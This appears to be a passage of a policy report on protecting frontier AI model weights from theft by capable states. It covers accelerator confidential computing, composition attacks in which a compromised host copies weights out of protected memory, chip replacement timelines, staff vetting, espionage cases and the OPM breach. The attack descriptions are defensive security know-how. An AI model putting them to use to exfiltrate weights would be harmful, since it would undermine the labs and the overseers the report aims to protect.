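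A lab could get better evidence from its own retrofit by moving similar teams into an isolated environment a few months apart, in random order, and comparing those already inside with those still waiting. It could measure the time needed to find a known fault, the number of repeated experiments and the share of staff who leave. The lab would have to follow the teams for long enough to separate the disruption of moving from the lasting burden of the rules. It would also have to count questions that researchers stopped asking, because a team that gives up on getting answers from another compartment will look less delayed than it is.

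## How long accelerators stay in service and when hardware protection arrives

A lab can announce new secrecy rules and enforce them the same week, but protection inside its accelerators takes much longer because engineers must design some of it into the chip before production begins. The lab must then buy the new chips and decide what to do with the old ones. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted nevertheless ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities.

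### What a software update cannot add

The draft SL5 standard asks for accelerators with several features that depend on physical circuits:

- A root of trust, which includes a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip uses it for attestation, which is signed evidence about which device and software are running. If the key were on the host, the computer that controls the accelerator, a thief who took over the host could copy it and impersonate the chip.
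- Memory that the host cannot read. If software on the host enforced this rule, the same thief could switch it off.
- Encrypted links between chips. Accelerators exchange so much data that encrypting it without dedicated circuits can slow them down badly.
- Tamper resistance, which detects or withstands an attempt to open or probe the chip. Data has to be unencrypted while the chip calculates with it, so the draft wants this protection for the computing cores and memory as well as for the keys.

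Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to require these features in purchase contracts and to test a sample of the delivered chips, for example by checking that the host cannot read protected memory. Chipmakers would also have to secure design and manufacturing, since an attacker who alters a chip at either stage can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

### What Nvidia's chips offer

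Nvidia introduced confidential computing for its accelerators (GPUs) with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that it relies on new features in the chip itself. A lab that still runs the older A100 therefore can't get the same protection by installing a new driver.

On a Hopper or Blackwell system, the lab's program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The main processor, made by Intel or AMD, hides the virtual machine's memory from the host's operating system. The driver in the virtual machine agrees on a secret key with the GPU, encrypts data and puts it in a shared area of memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The host can read the shared area but finds only encrypted data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes this as extending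 the boundary of trust from the main processor to the GPU.

Blackwell added encryption to the links between GPUs in a protected environment, and Rubin raised the number of GPUs one environment can cover from eight to 72.

| Generation | GPUs in one protected environment | Links between those GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One, or eight in a separate mode | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell | Up to eight | Encrypted |
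| Rubin | 72, in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Encrypted |

In its announcement of the eight-GPU mode for Hopper, Nvidia says it removed encryption from NVLink, the high-speed connection between GPUs, to improve performance. Anyone who managed to tap that connection could read the data. Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits that work at or near the link's full speed, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Owners of Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can't add those circuits.

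Nvidia announced the Rubin rack at the CES trade show in 2026. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every data path across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia calls it the first such protected environment to span a whole rack, and its product page lists the rack as in full production. These claims come from the maker and the trade press, not from independent tests. Frontier training also uses many racks. A job on 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 racks, and the lab would still have to protect the traffic between them.

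### What the protection costs in speed

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises confidential computing at 98% of normal performance and reports a test on eight-GPU Blackwell hardware running a 397-billion-parameter Qwen language model. The company measured tokens per second per GPU with the protection on and off, in 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests.

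Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98% of normal speed, and the average was about 96%. The average loss was 4.9% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. Confidential mode adds a delay each time the main processor sends work to the GPU, so work sent in many small pieces slows down more than work sent in a few large ones.

A 4% loss on 100,000 accelerators is equivalent to switching off 4,000 of them, which is a real expense but probably a small one compared with the loss of a leading model. Nvidia measured only a finished model answering requests, so the test does not show how much the protection would slow training. To reduce the slowdown, engineers had also adapted two widely used programs for running models, and a lab with its own software might have to do the same work.

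Incompatible software may be a bigger problem than lost speed. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that companies can move any model into a protected environment without changing their code. But the release notes Nvidia (2025) published in August list dozens of programming functions that do not work in confidential mode. One incompatible feature is GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data between a GPU's memory and a network adapter without going through the main processor. Large training jobs commonly use it to connect machines. A lab that relied on it in 2025 would have had to either redesign how those machines exchanged data or leave them unprotected.

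Confidential mode also turns off the counters that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Nvidia offers a development mode in which the counters work, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. An engineer investigating a slow training run would therefore need a separate test machine without the protected weights.

### What Blackwell still lacks

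Nvidia designed confidential computing mainly for customers who don't trust the company whose computers they rent. It is also useful to a lab whose host machines might be under a thief's control, but it falls short of the draft SL5 standard.

On Blackwell, checking code depends on the protected area in the main processor, as memory isolation does. The GPU's trusted computing base therefore includes a processor from another company and the operating system inside the virtual machine. A serious flaw in either could expose the weights, even if the GPU worked perfectly. VentureBeat describes the newer Rubin system's protected environment as including the main processors too, so Rubin probably still has this dependency.

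Thiergart and colleagues also warn about composition attacks, in which a thief combines operations that are each permitted. For example, an accelerator might allow the host to copy one block of memory to another and to collect a model's results. A thief who controls the host could copy weights into the memory that holds results, then collect them. Checking that each operation comes from an approved program would not stop this, because both operations would pass the check.

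The draft suggests two remedies. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the lab could combine many operations into one larger program that the host cannot rearrange. The lab could build these programs without the chipmaker's help, but it would have to verify that they don't leak data, alone or together. The draft leaves open whether either method would work for training and interpretability research.

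According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as inserting a device into a connection to record the data passing through it. The draft's claim that commercial protections exclude physical attacks is therefore slightly too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur do exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", which presumably include much of what a state's laboratory could do with a chip in its possession. They also exclude attempts to put a system out of action, for example by cutting its power.

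Physical security can make up for some of the protection a chip lacks. The draft calls for shielded racks that block the faint radio signals computers give off, and for two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is in the protected rooms. These measures help less if one of the authorized people works for the thief, or if somebody tampered with the chip before it reached the building, so Thiergart and colleagues require both guarded rooms and protected chips.

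### Ascend-CC and the hardware already in a chip

Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich have built a system that leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, adapted Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that it would keep a model secret even if an attacker controlled the entire host. When the same party owns the model and the data, it works like this:

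1. The owner verifies the chip's identity and software, agrees on a secret key with it, and encrypts the model before the host receives it.
2. The host copies the encrypted model and data to the accelerator and tells it to start.
3. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds them.
4. It checks the model's programs, and the order in which they will run, against cryptographic codes that the owner prepared.
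5. It decrypts the weights and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the results, and only then lets the host collect them.

The accelerator must cut off the host before decrypting the weights, because otherwise a thief could read them before the cutoff. The fourth step defends against composition attacks, because the host can no longer add, remove or rearrange operations.

The researchers made these changes without new hardware by rewriting the accelerator's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. This was possible because the Ascend 910A already had the necessary parts: a secret key from the factory, a circuit that controls access to its memory, and general-purpose cores with instructions for encryption. If an accelerator lacks such circuits, protection has to wait for a new chip, because an update can't add them.

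A lab could not have made this change alone, because the chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Labs therefore have a reason to ask chipmakers for security circuits even before anyone has decided exactly how to use them. An unused circuit takes up some space on the chip, but if a needed circuit is left out, the protection may have to wait for the next generation of hardware.

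Dhar and colleagues report that the protection slowed one 8-billion-parameter model by 0.028% and a much smaller model by 0.91%. These results are encouraging, but they come from the maker's own researchers and cover only models of at most 13 billion parameters answering requests. The researchers argue informally that the design is secure but offer no mathematical proof. They assume the accelerator itself is trustworthy and exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

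Dhar and colleagues compared 13 earlier designs and knew of only two that exclude the host in this way. One used reprogrammable chips. The other, for a Graphcore accelerator, needed extensive hardware changes and could not support interactive work. They believe their own approach would extend to GPUs and Google's TPUs, but they tested it only on the Ascend.

### From a requirement to a protected cluster

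If a security feature needs new circuits, a lab first has to decide what it wants and persuade a chipmaker to include it. Engineers then design the chip, a factory produces it, and the lab waits for delivery. Programmers also have to write the software that makes the feature usable. Old chips stay in service throughout, and the last of them may have arrived shortly before the new ones.

The following timetable uses invented durations for a lab that states its requirement in January 2027.

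| Stage | Time needed | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the feature with a chipmaker | 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| Design the chip | 2.5 years | End of 2029 |
| Produce and deliver the first chips | 1 year | End of 2030 |
| Make the feature work across a cluster | 1 year | End of 2031 |
| Retire the last old chips, each after six years | 6 years from the last purchase | End of 2036 |

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to meet its standard by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. A lab can move that quickly only if it already has chips with the right features on site. On this timetable, a requirement first raised in 2027 would come too late.

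Software support can lag well behind the hardware, as it has at Nvidia. The white paper on Hopper's confidential computing first appeared in July 2023, for early access, and the general-access edition followed in February 2024. Support for a single GPU came before support for groups of eight. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, confidential virtual machines on the Blackwell B200 were still limited to one GPU each. These machines also could not yet replace their encryption keys while running. Replacing keys limits how much data a thief can collect under any one key.

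At that time, eight B200s came with circuits for encrypting the links between them, but their owner could not use those circuits in confidential mode. In the forum thread, an Nvidia representative promised support in a later release, and a user eventually reported that all eight GPUs were working with encrypted links. One user's report is weak evidence of how well the feature works, but Nvidia's later speed test also used eight-GPU Blackwell hardware.

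A lab that upgrades its GPUs may also need new servers. Blackwell supports a faster method that encrypts data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, without using the shared area of memory. The method works only if the processor, the GPU and any switch between them all support it. If the lab kept its old servers, it would have to keep using the slower method.

### Accounting life and real use

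Company accounts give a rough guide to how long old chips will stay in service, because accountants spread the price of a machine over its expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. A $30,000 accelerator expected to last six years costs its owner $5,000 a year in the accounts. If the company had instead expected it to last five years, the annual cost would be $6,000 for the same chip.

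A chip's actual service life can be shorter or longer than its accounting life. A company may use a chip to train its largest models for two years, then to answer customers' requests, and finally to run small experiments after its value in the accounts has reached zero. If electricity is scarce, the company may remove a working chip early because a newer one does more calculations with the same power. Each new use also changes who can access the chip and which model weights it holds, so a security team can't rely on the accountants' list to find the weights.

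Depreciation can make managers reluctant to retire chips for security reasons. After four years, the $30,000 accelerator is still worth $10,000 in the accounts, so the company would have to report a $10,000 loss if it scrapped the chip. But it has already spent that money. If the chip would earn only another $6,000 after electricity and upkeep, and has no resale value, retiring it really costs the company $6,000. A lab that rents its accelerators may not get to make this choice, because the cloud company owns them.

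### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

If a lab buys more computing capacity every year, its newest chips soon make up most of its total. Let g be the continuous growth rate of purchases, measured by capacity, and L the number of years each chip stays in service. Purchases made s years ago were then e^(−gs) times as large as today's.

Adding up the purchases of the last t years gives an amount proportional to (1 − e^(−gt))/g. Everything still in service dates from the last L years, and adds up to (1 − e^(−gL))/g in the same units. The share of capacity that the lab bought in the last t years is therefore

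(1 − e^(−gt)) ÷ (1 − e^(−gL)).

With no growth, this becomes t/L. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.916. The table shows the result for chips that last six years, assuming everything the lab buys after a certain date has the new protection.

| Years after the switch | No growth | Purchases grow 1.5-fold a year | Purchases grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
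| 1 | 17% | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 84% |
| 4 | 67% | 88% | 98% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A fast-growing lab would therefore have most of its capacity on protected chips within a year, while a lab that only replaced old chips would need more than three years. At 2.5-fold growth, service life has little effect on the protected share, which after two years would be 86% if chips lasted four years and 84% if they lasted eight. With no growth, extending service life from four years to eight would cut the two-year share from 50% to 25%.

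Growth reduces the old chips' share of the total but does not remove them. If a lab has 100 units of capacity on the day of the switch and grows 2.5-fold a year, after two years it has 625 units, of which about 98 are old. Without growth, it would have 100 units, of which about 67 are old. The growing lab has more unprotected hardware left because it bought most of its old chips shortly before the switch, so fewer of them are due for retirement.

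For theft, those 98 units matter more than the percentage, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for it on the weakest machine. A lab can keep its most valuable models off the old chips. The draft SL5 standard lets lower-risk models run outside the weight enclaves, so the old chips could still run those. If 60% of capacity has the new protection after a year, and that is enough to train and run the lab's best models, the lab can move them without waiting for the rest. Keeping those models off old chips will be difficult when protected chips are scarce and a team with a deadline asks to use some old ones.

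The calculation also depends on purchases continuing to grow. If a lab's purchases halved every year instead, the chips from the last two years would make up only about 5% of its capacity. The lab would probably also keep its old chips longer, since it would have less money to replace them. A downturn in the industry could therefore leave labs with a large stock of unprotected accelerators for years.

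The lab's stock of unprotected chips will grow while it waits for the first protected ones. If the wait lasts four years and purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, the lab's capacity will increase about 39-fold before any of its chips have the new protection.

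## Vetting researchers who already work at the lab

A lab can't keep its best models away from the researchers who build them, the way it can keep them off old accelerators. To withstand a capable state, it also has to consider whether any of those researchers might be helping one. Vetting means deciding whether to trust someone with sensitive work. The US government's definition, which RAND quotes, covers people "both when they're hired and throughout their federal service". A startup that checked its early employees only lightly has to do much of this vetting when they already work there.

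Vetting protects a lab's secrets better before hiring than after, because a researcher who fails a check after three years already knows many of them and will still know them if she is dismissed.

A lab can also turn down an applicant with little harm if other good people applied. If an existing researcher fails vetting, the lab has to move her to less sensitive work or lose her, and a rival lab may hire her the same week. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids her to pass on what she learned, but her old employer would struggle to prove that she had.

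A lab can make applicants wait until they have been vetted, but it needs its existing researchers to keep working. Suppose 400 of them work with sensitive models, and each check takes 243 days, the current average for a Top Secret clearance at a US defense contractor. If the lab suspended everyone's access during the checks, it would lose about 266 years of research time, but if it didn't, a spy among them would have eight more months of access. The lab could start with the few people able to copy model weights, which would shorten the period of greatest danger without stopping everyone's work.

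The lab has an advantage in vetting existing staff because it has already watched them work. It has records of what they accessed, and their colleagues know them well, although colleagues may explain away strange behavior by someone they like.

### A US clearance, step by step

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information. For an employee of a private company, the process normally has five steps:

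1. Sponsorship. The company needs a facility clearance, which makes it eligible for classified work, and it cannot nominate itself. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a government body or an already cleared contractor must show that the company needs classified information for a specific contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the company's owners, including investors.
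2. Questionnaire. The employee fills in a long form, the SF-86, about matters such as past jobs, debts, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and crimes.
3. Investigation. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives. Some agencies add a polygraph, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* describes for the CIA.
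4. Adjudication. Officials weigh what the investigators found against published guidelines and decide whether the person is eligible.
5. Continuous vetting. Automated record checks alert security staff to new problems for as long as the person keeps the clearance. This has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations.

ClearanceJobs reported the latest average times for defense contractors' staff, which DCSA presented at a 2026 meeting.

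| Phase | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case and collecting the employee's answers | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Other official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council is in charge of reforming the system. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives average investigation times of 60 days for the high-risk group that includes Top Secret and 40 days for the group that includes Secret. But those averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases. If nine cases take 100 days and the tenth takes 1,000, the fastest 90% average 100 days, while all ten average 190. The council is switching to the average of all cases.

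Even the older figures were often wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more, and that much of the data reported from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait for a clearance. As a result, nobody can say with much confidence how much the process has sped up.

The government lets about 80% of its new workers start on a preliminary decision, based on partial checks such as fingerprints and a clean form, though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. The danger is that the full investigation then never happens. Homeland Security Newswire relays a report that one White House aide worked there for more than a year before completing the normal process. A lab that lets its researchers keep their access during vetting would need a firm end date for that access.

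Continuous vetting also creates work for investigators. DCSA has enrolled about 984,000 contractor employees, roughly a quarter of everyone in its program. In three months of 2026, its backlog of alerts that needed an investigator grew from 9,000 to 27,000. Contractors complained that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, although some of the people flagged were still in trusted jobs.

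Sponsorship is the main obstacle to getting a frontier lab's researchers cleared. Weights that a lab trained with its own money are not normally classified, so the lab can't get its researchers cleared merely because the weights are valuable. If it has a classified contract, it can seek clearances for the people who work on that contract, but this may leave out most of the people who train its models.

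### What a private employer cannot do

A lab could instead run its own version of the process, but with much weaker tools. Government investigators can search intelligence files. If American spies have learned that a foreign service recruited a certain engineer, that fact may be recorded only in a classified file that the engineer's employer has no right to see.

The lab also cannot compel answers from an employee, her relatives or her bank. The government doesn't force anyone to apply for a clearance either, but deliberately lying on the application form is a federal crime, whereas an employee who lies to a private company mostly risks her job. A 1988 federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff.

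State law adds further limits. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must tell the person what the inquiry covers, obtain written permission and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts Senate testimony that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment is no use if its subject can read it. The requirements also protect ordinary workers from secret and possibly mistaken accusations, and AI researchers would lose that protection if they were exempted.

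US law limits a lab's ability to avoid the problem by employing only Americans in sensitive jobs. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to treat workers differently because of their national origin. Immigration law also forbids them to hire or fire on the basis of citizenship status, a protection that covers citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Both laws make exceptions for requirements that the government imposes, such as a clearance for classified work, but these exceptions don't cover a company's own worry about spies.

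The simplest way to stay within these rules is to ask everyone in the same job the same questions. This also improves security, since a foreign intelligence service can bribe Americans too. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two of the most damaging spies in US history, were American-born.

### Five tiers in the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard would have labs build the closest private substitute for government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it gives to protected models and critical systems. The government's scheme for national security jobs, set out in eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, has three levels, based on how much damage a person in the job could do.

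| Level | Checks | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A disclosure form modeled on the SF-86; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on outside jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel; two-person approval of some actions |
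| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians of weights; restrictions after leaving |

The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At a lab with 2,000 employees, that means more than 1,300 screenings a year, not counting those for new staff. Only people at SenL-5 could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least one of them would have to take part in any sensitive operation on weights.

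How a lab handles researchers who haven't yet finished the vetting process matters a great deal if it adopts the process while operating. The draft allows them provisional access with extra safeguards but leaves the details to a separate document. Tighter permissions would limit the harm they could do in the meantime.

Some of the rules may also be hard to apply where the labs are. Thiergart and colleagues list two unresolved questions: how to monitor staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, and how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. California also has a rule against contracts that keep people from joining competitors, so restrictions on departing SenL-5 staff there might have to be limited to confidentiality.

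It is unclear whether any private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and think labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Gekker and colleagues also list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as an area where government and industry should cooperate, though their experts did not place it among their ten top priorities.

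In June 2026, the president issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. That help could include assistance with vetting personnel. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and give a lab only a recommendation about someone's access. Labs could then benefit from files they cannot see, but a researcher might lose her job for reasons that neither she nor her employer could examine.

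### Foreign researchers and export law

A sudden government order can badly disrupt a lab that has no system for foreign staff. On June 12, 2026, a week after that memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

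The order rests on an old legal idea. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities manage such exports with technology control plans, written procedures for deciding who may see what. The Commerce Department expects these plans to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

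Just Security proposes that frontier labs adapt these plans. An ordinary plan records who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, for example during a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon. A lab would therefore record employees' prompts to its models and the models' responses.

The amount of screening would depend on the job:

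- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their ties to certain countries.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face scrutiny modeled on the government's own guidelines for clearances, with continuous vetting afterward.

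Some cases would still need a license. Each application covers one person, and the lab must keep that person away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. Chinese nationals face the greatest difficulty, because they have no license exception like those for partner countries, and the policy under the separate rules on military technology is to refuse them licenses. Just Security would probably bar them from certain weapons tests but not from advanced models in general.

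Hostile governments can threaten foreign researchers' relatives at home. That risk is the case for excluding foreigners altogether, but doing so would be very damaging. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a study that Just Security cites. Another study found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions. China recruits actively, so a purge could send it the expertise that the purge was meant to protect.

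The alternative favored in Just Security is to judge people by their contacts and conduct. But the rules on military technology treat regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens as signs of risk, and both are part of normal family life for a researcher whose parents live in Shanghai. Such a test will flag many loyal people, and the number of false alarms matters a great deal when real spies are rare.

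### Ten spies among 10,000 people

The US National Research Council worked out this problem for the polygraph in its 2003 report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. A polygraph records signs such as breathing and sweating while a person answers questions. The council's committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than many critics would accept. It compared two thresholds for failing the test.

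| Result | Strict setting: spies | Strict setting: others | Lenient setting: spies | Lenient setting: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

The strict setting catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails only 16% of the others. But because there are 9,990 others, 1,606 people fail and only 8 of them are spies. The chance that someone who failed is a spy is

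8 ÷ 1,606 ≈ 0.5%, or about one in 200.

Under the lenient setting, the share of people failing the test who are spies rises to 2 in 41, or about 5%, but eight of the ten spies pass and may then be trusted more than before. Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying for Moscow. The committee expected polygraphs to be less accurate in general screening than in questioning about a particular crime, so the table may overstate the test's accuracy.

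The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of people who really are spies, which no test can avoid. Background checks have the same problem, though nobody has measured their error rates for AI researchers. If a lab had 2,000 employees, two of them spies, a check as accurate as the strict setting would flag about 320 innocent people. Removing that many working researchers would cripple the lab, a harm beyond the unfairness of rejecting as many innocent applicants.

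A sensible lab would treat a failed check as a reason to look further. If a second, unrelated check had the same error rates, the council's 1,606 people would shrink to about 262, including six or seven spies. Only about one in 41 of those flagged would be a spy, and the second check would have missed one or two more of the ten. Repeating the polygraph would help less, since someone who can stay calm once can probably do it again. If an investigator spent a week on each of the 1,606 people, the follow-up would take about 31 years of work.

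Vetting can do some good without identifying anyone. The council accepted that polygraphs may deter some people and get others to confess, even if the readings are unreliable. A spy might also turn down a job that requires regular questions about money and travel. But a lab that began vetting late would get less of this benefit, because the spy might already work there.

### What happened when governments vetted their own staff

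The United States has vetted existing employees on a very large scale. In March 1947, President Truman ordered a loyalty check of every civilian employee of the executive branch, including those who had worked there for decades. The FBI checked their names against its files and investigated anyone it found damaging information about. A loyalty board then heard the case. The accused could bring a lawyer, but often never learned who had informed on them.

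The government screened more than 5 million people from 1947 to 1956, dismissed about 2,700 and saw about 12,000 resign, according to a commonly cited estimate. The later years fall under the broader program President Eisenhower introduced in 1953. Dismissals and resignations together were about 0.3% of those screened, and more than four people resigned for each one dismissed. The totals don't show how many of those who resigned had something to hide and how many simply refused to face a hearing.

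The program seems to have caught few spies, if any. Seth Richardson, who chaired its review board, told senators in 1950 that it had not found a single case of espionage. In 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst who was passing documents to the Soviet Union, but it had found her through decrypted Soviet messages, which a private lab doesn't have. Legal flaws in the FBI's methods kept her from serving her sentence.

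The loyalty program is an imperfect guide for labs. It screened for political beliefs and associations, which are poor evidence of spying, and it covered clerks and postal workers as well as people with access to secrets. A program aimed at a few hundred researchers with access to model weights would produce fewer false alarms because it would test fewer people.

The nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer parallel to an AI lab. In 1999, the Energy Department began to polygraph scientists there who had held clearances for years. It was reacting to the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected of giving weapons secrets to China. Lee had taken a polygraph in December 1998. The examiners thought he had passed, but FBI reviewers who later looked at the same charts disagreed. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count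 of mishandling defense information.

Congress widened the program until it could have covered about 20,000 people. Scientists objected, the program hurt morale much as stricter secrecy does, and the department commissioned the National Research Council's study. The committee concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees. The department kept its policy at first, but later in 2003 it proposed cutting mandatory testing to about 4,500 people. New rules in 2006 moved away from routine polygraphs and toward testing people at random or when there were specific grounds for suspicion.

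The department took about seven years to move from testing nearly everyone in sensitive jobs to a narrower program, and its workforce already held government clearances at the start. An AI lab would begin with people who had never agreed to such vetting.

### Would vetting have caught Ding or Alfozan?

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken files about the computing systems that Google uses to train AI models.

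Google hired Ding in 2019. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported in 2024 that, according to the original charges, he began copying files about three years after he was hired and uploaded more than 500 over roughly a year. A check at hiring could hardly have found the copying, which had not begun, and probably would not have found a plan for it either.

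Later vetting had a better chance of catching him. According to the charges, he secretly worked for two Chinese startups, one of which he founded, and took business trips to China in October 2022 and November 2023. In December 2023, 14 months after the first trip, Google confronted him about some uploads. Under the draft SL5 schedule for the most sensitive jobs, the lab would have rescreened him at least once in those 14 months, and he would have had to report foreign contacts, outside work and travel. He could have lied, but he pitched one of his companies to investors at a conference, so somebody who looked might have noticed.

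Vetting alone would not have stopped the deceptions prosecutors described. Direct monitoring of Ding's files would probably have been more effective. Prosecutors said he avoided notice by copying text into Apple's Notes application, turning it into PDFs and uploading those to his own account. They also said a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was there.

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, on October 9, 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using a hidden device to record conversations. He first appeared in court on October 13. The charge is so far unproven, and Qazinform's *OpenAI engineer charged over hidden recorder* notes that he is presumed innocent.

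OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on September 30, about two days after someone had installed it. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026) reports that the arrested engineer joined the company in July 2025 and had been a permanent US resident since 2020. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

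Even if the accusation is true, it is unclear whether vetting would have helped. The published accounts mention no criminal record, debt or hidden tie to a foreign service that a background check could have found, and no allegation that he worked for a government, although investigators may know more than they have released. His LinkedIn profile lists degrees from leading American universities and earlier jobs at Meta and Microsoft. Reuters could not verify these, but a routine check would presumably have confirmed them.

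US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a technology control plan that screened only foreign persons would not have screened him. This is another reason to base screening on a person's job.

The alleged warning signs appeared shortly before the recorder did. According to the FBI's complaint, Alfozan spent about a month asking an AI tool about meeting rooms and calendars. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* adds that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Continuous monitoring could have detected either pattern, but many employees look up meeting rooms, so flagging such searches would produce many false alarms. Investigators also cite questions about building audio recorders and encrypting storage cards, which came from a chatbot account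 linked to his wife that an employer's vetting would not normally cover.

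## What happened when the United States government tried to secure networks already in use

In 2014, hackers copied records of background investigations on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then handled most of them for the federal government, including those for security clearances. The director of national intelligence later called China the leading suspect. Auditors had warned OPM about its security for years, and the government spent the following decade trying to repair federal networks while they stayed in use. Federal auditors publish much of what they find, so this retrofit is far easier to study than one inside a private company.

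### Warnings since 2007

Esser (2015), OPM's assistant inspector general for audits, traced the warnings back to fiscal year 2007 in his testimony to Congress, *OPM*. That year, the auditors reported that the agency lacked security policies. In 2009, they added that it had no central team able to enforce any. Each office ran its own systems, and the person responsible for their security often had another full-time job and no security training. OPM began to centralize this work in 2012. The auditors saw real improvement, but the equipment was still scattered and hard to protect.

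Federal agencies must assess each system's security and formally authorize it before it runs. In fiscal year 2014, 11 of the 47 major systems at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) were running without a valid authorization. Two of the 11 hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself, and two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The auditors advised OPM's director to consider shutting down the unauthorized systems, but she didn't shut down any of them.

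The director, Katherine Archuleta, had a serious reason to keep those systems running. She told senators that without them, retirees would have gone unpaid and OPM could not have issued new clearances (Archuleta, 2015, *Under Attack*). By then, OPM had extended the authorizations or granted limited ones for all but one of the systems. That ended most of the violations on paper, but extending an authorization doesn't make a system safer.

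OPM also had no accurate list of its servers and databases. It owned good scanning tools, but some scans failed because the tools lacked the right credentials, and some servers went unscanned.

More than 95% of workstations at the Office of Personnel Management required a smart card to join the network. That figure was misleading, because none of the agency's 47 major applications required a card to log in, years after the deadline for all federal systems to do so. An intruder who got onto the network another way needed only a username and password to open an application.

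### An upgrade that revealed the theft

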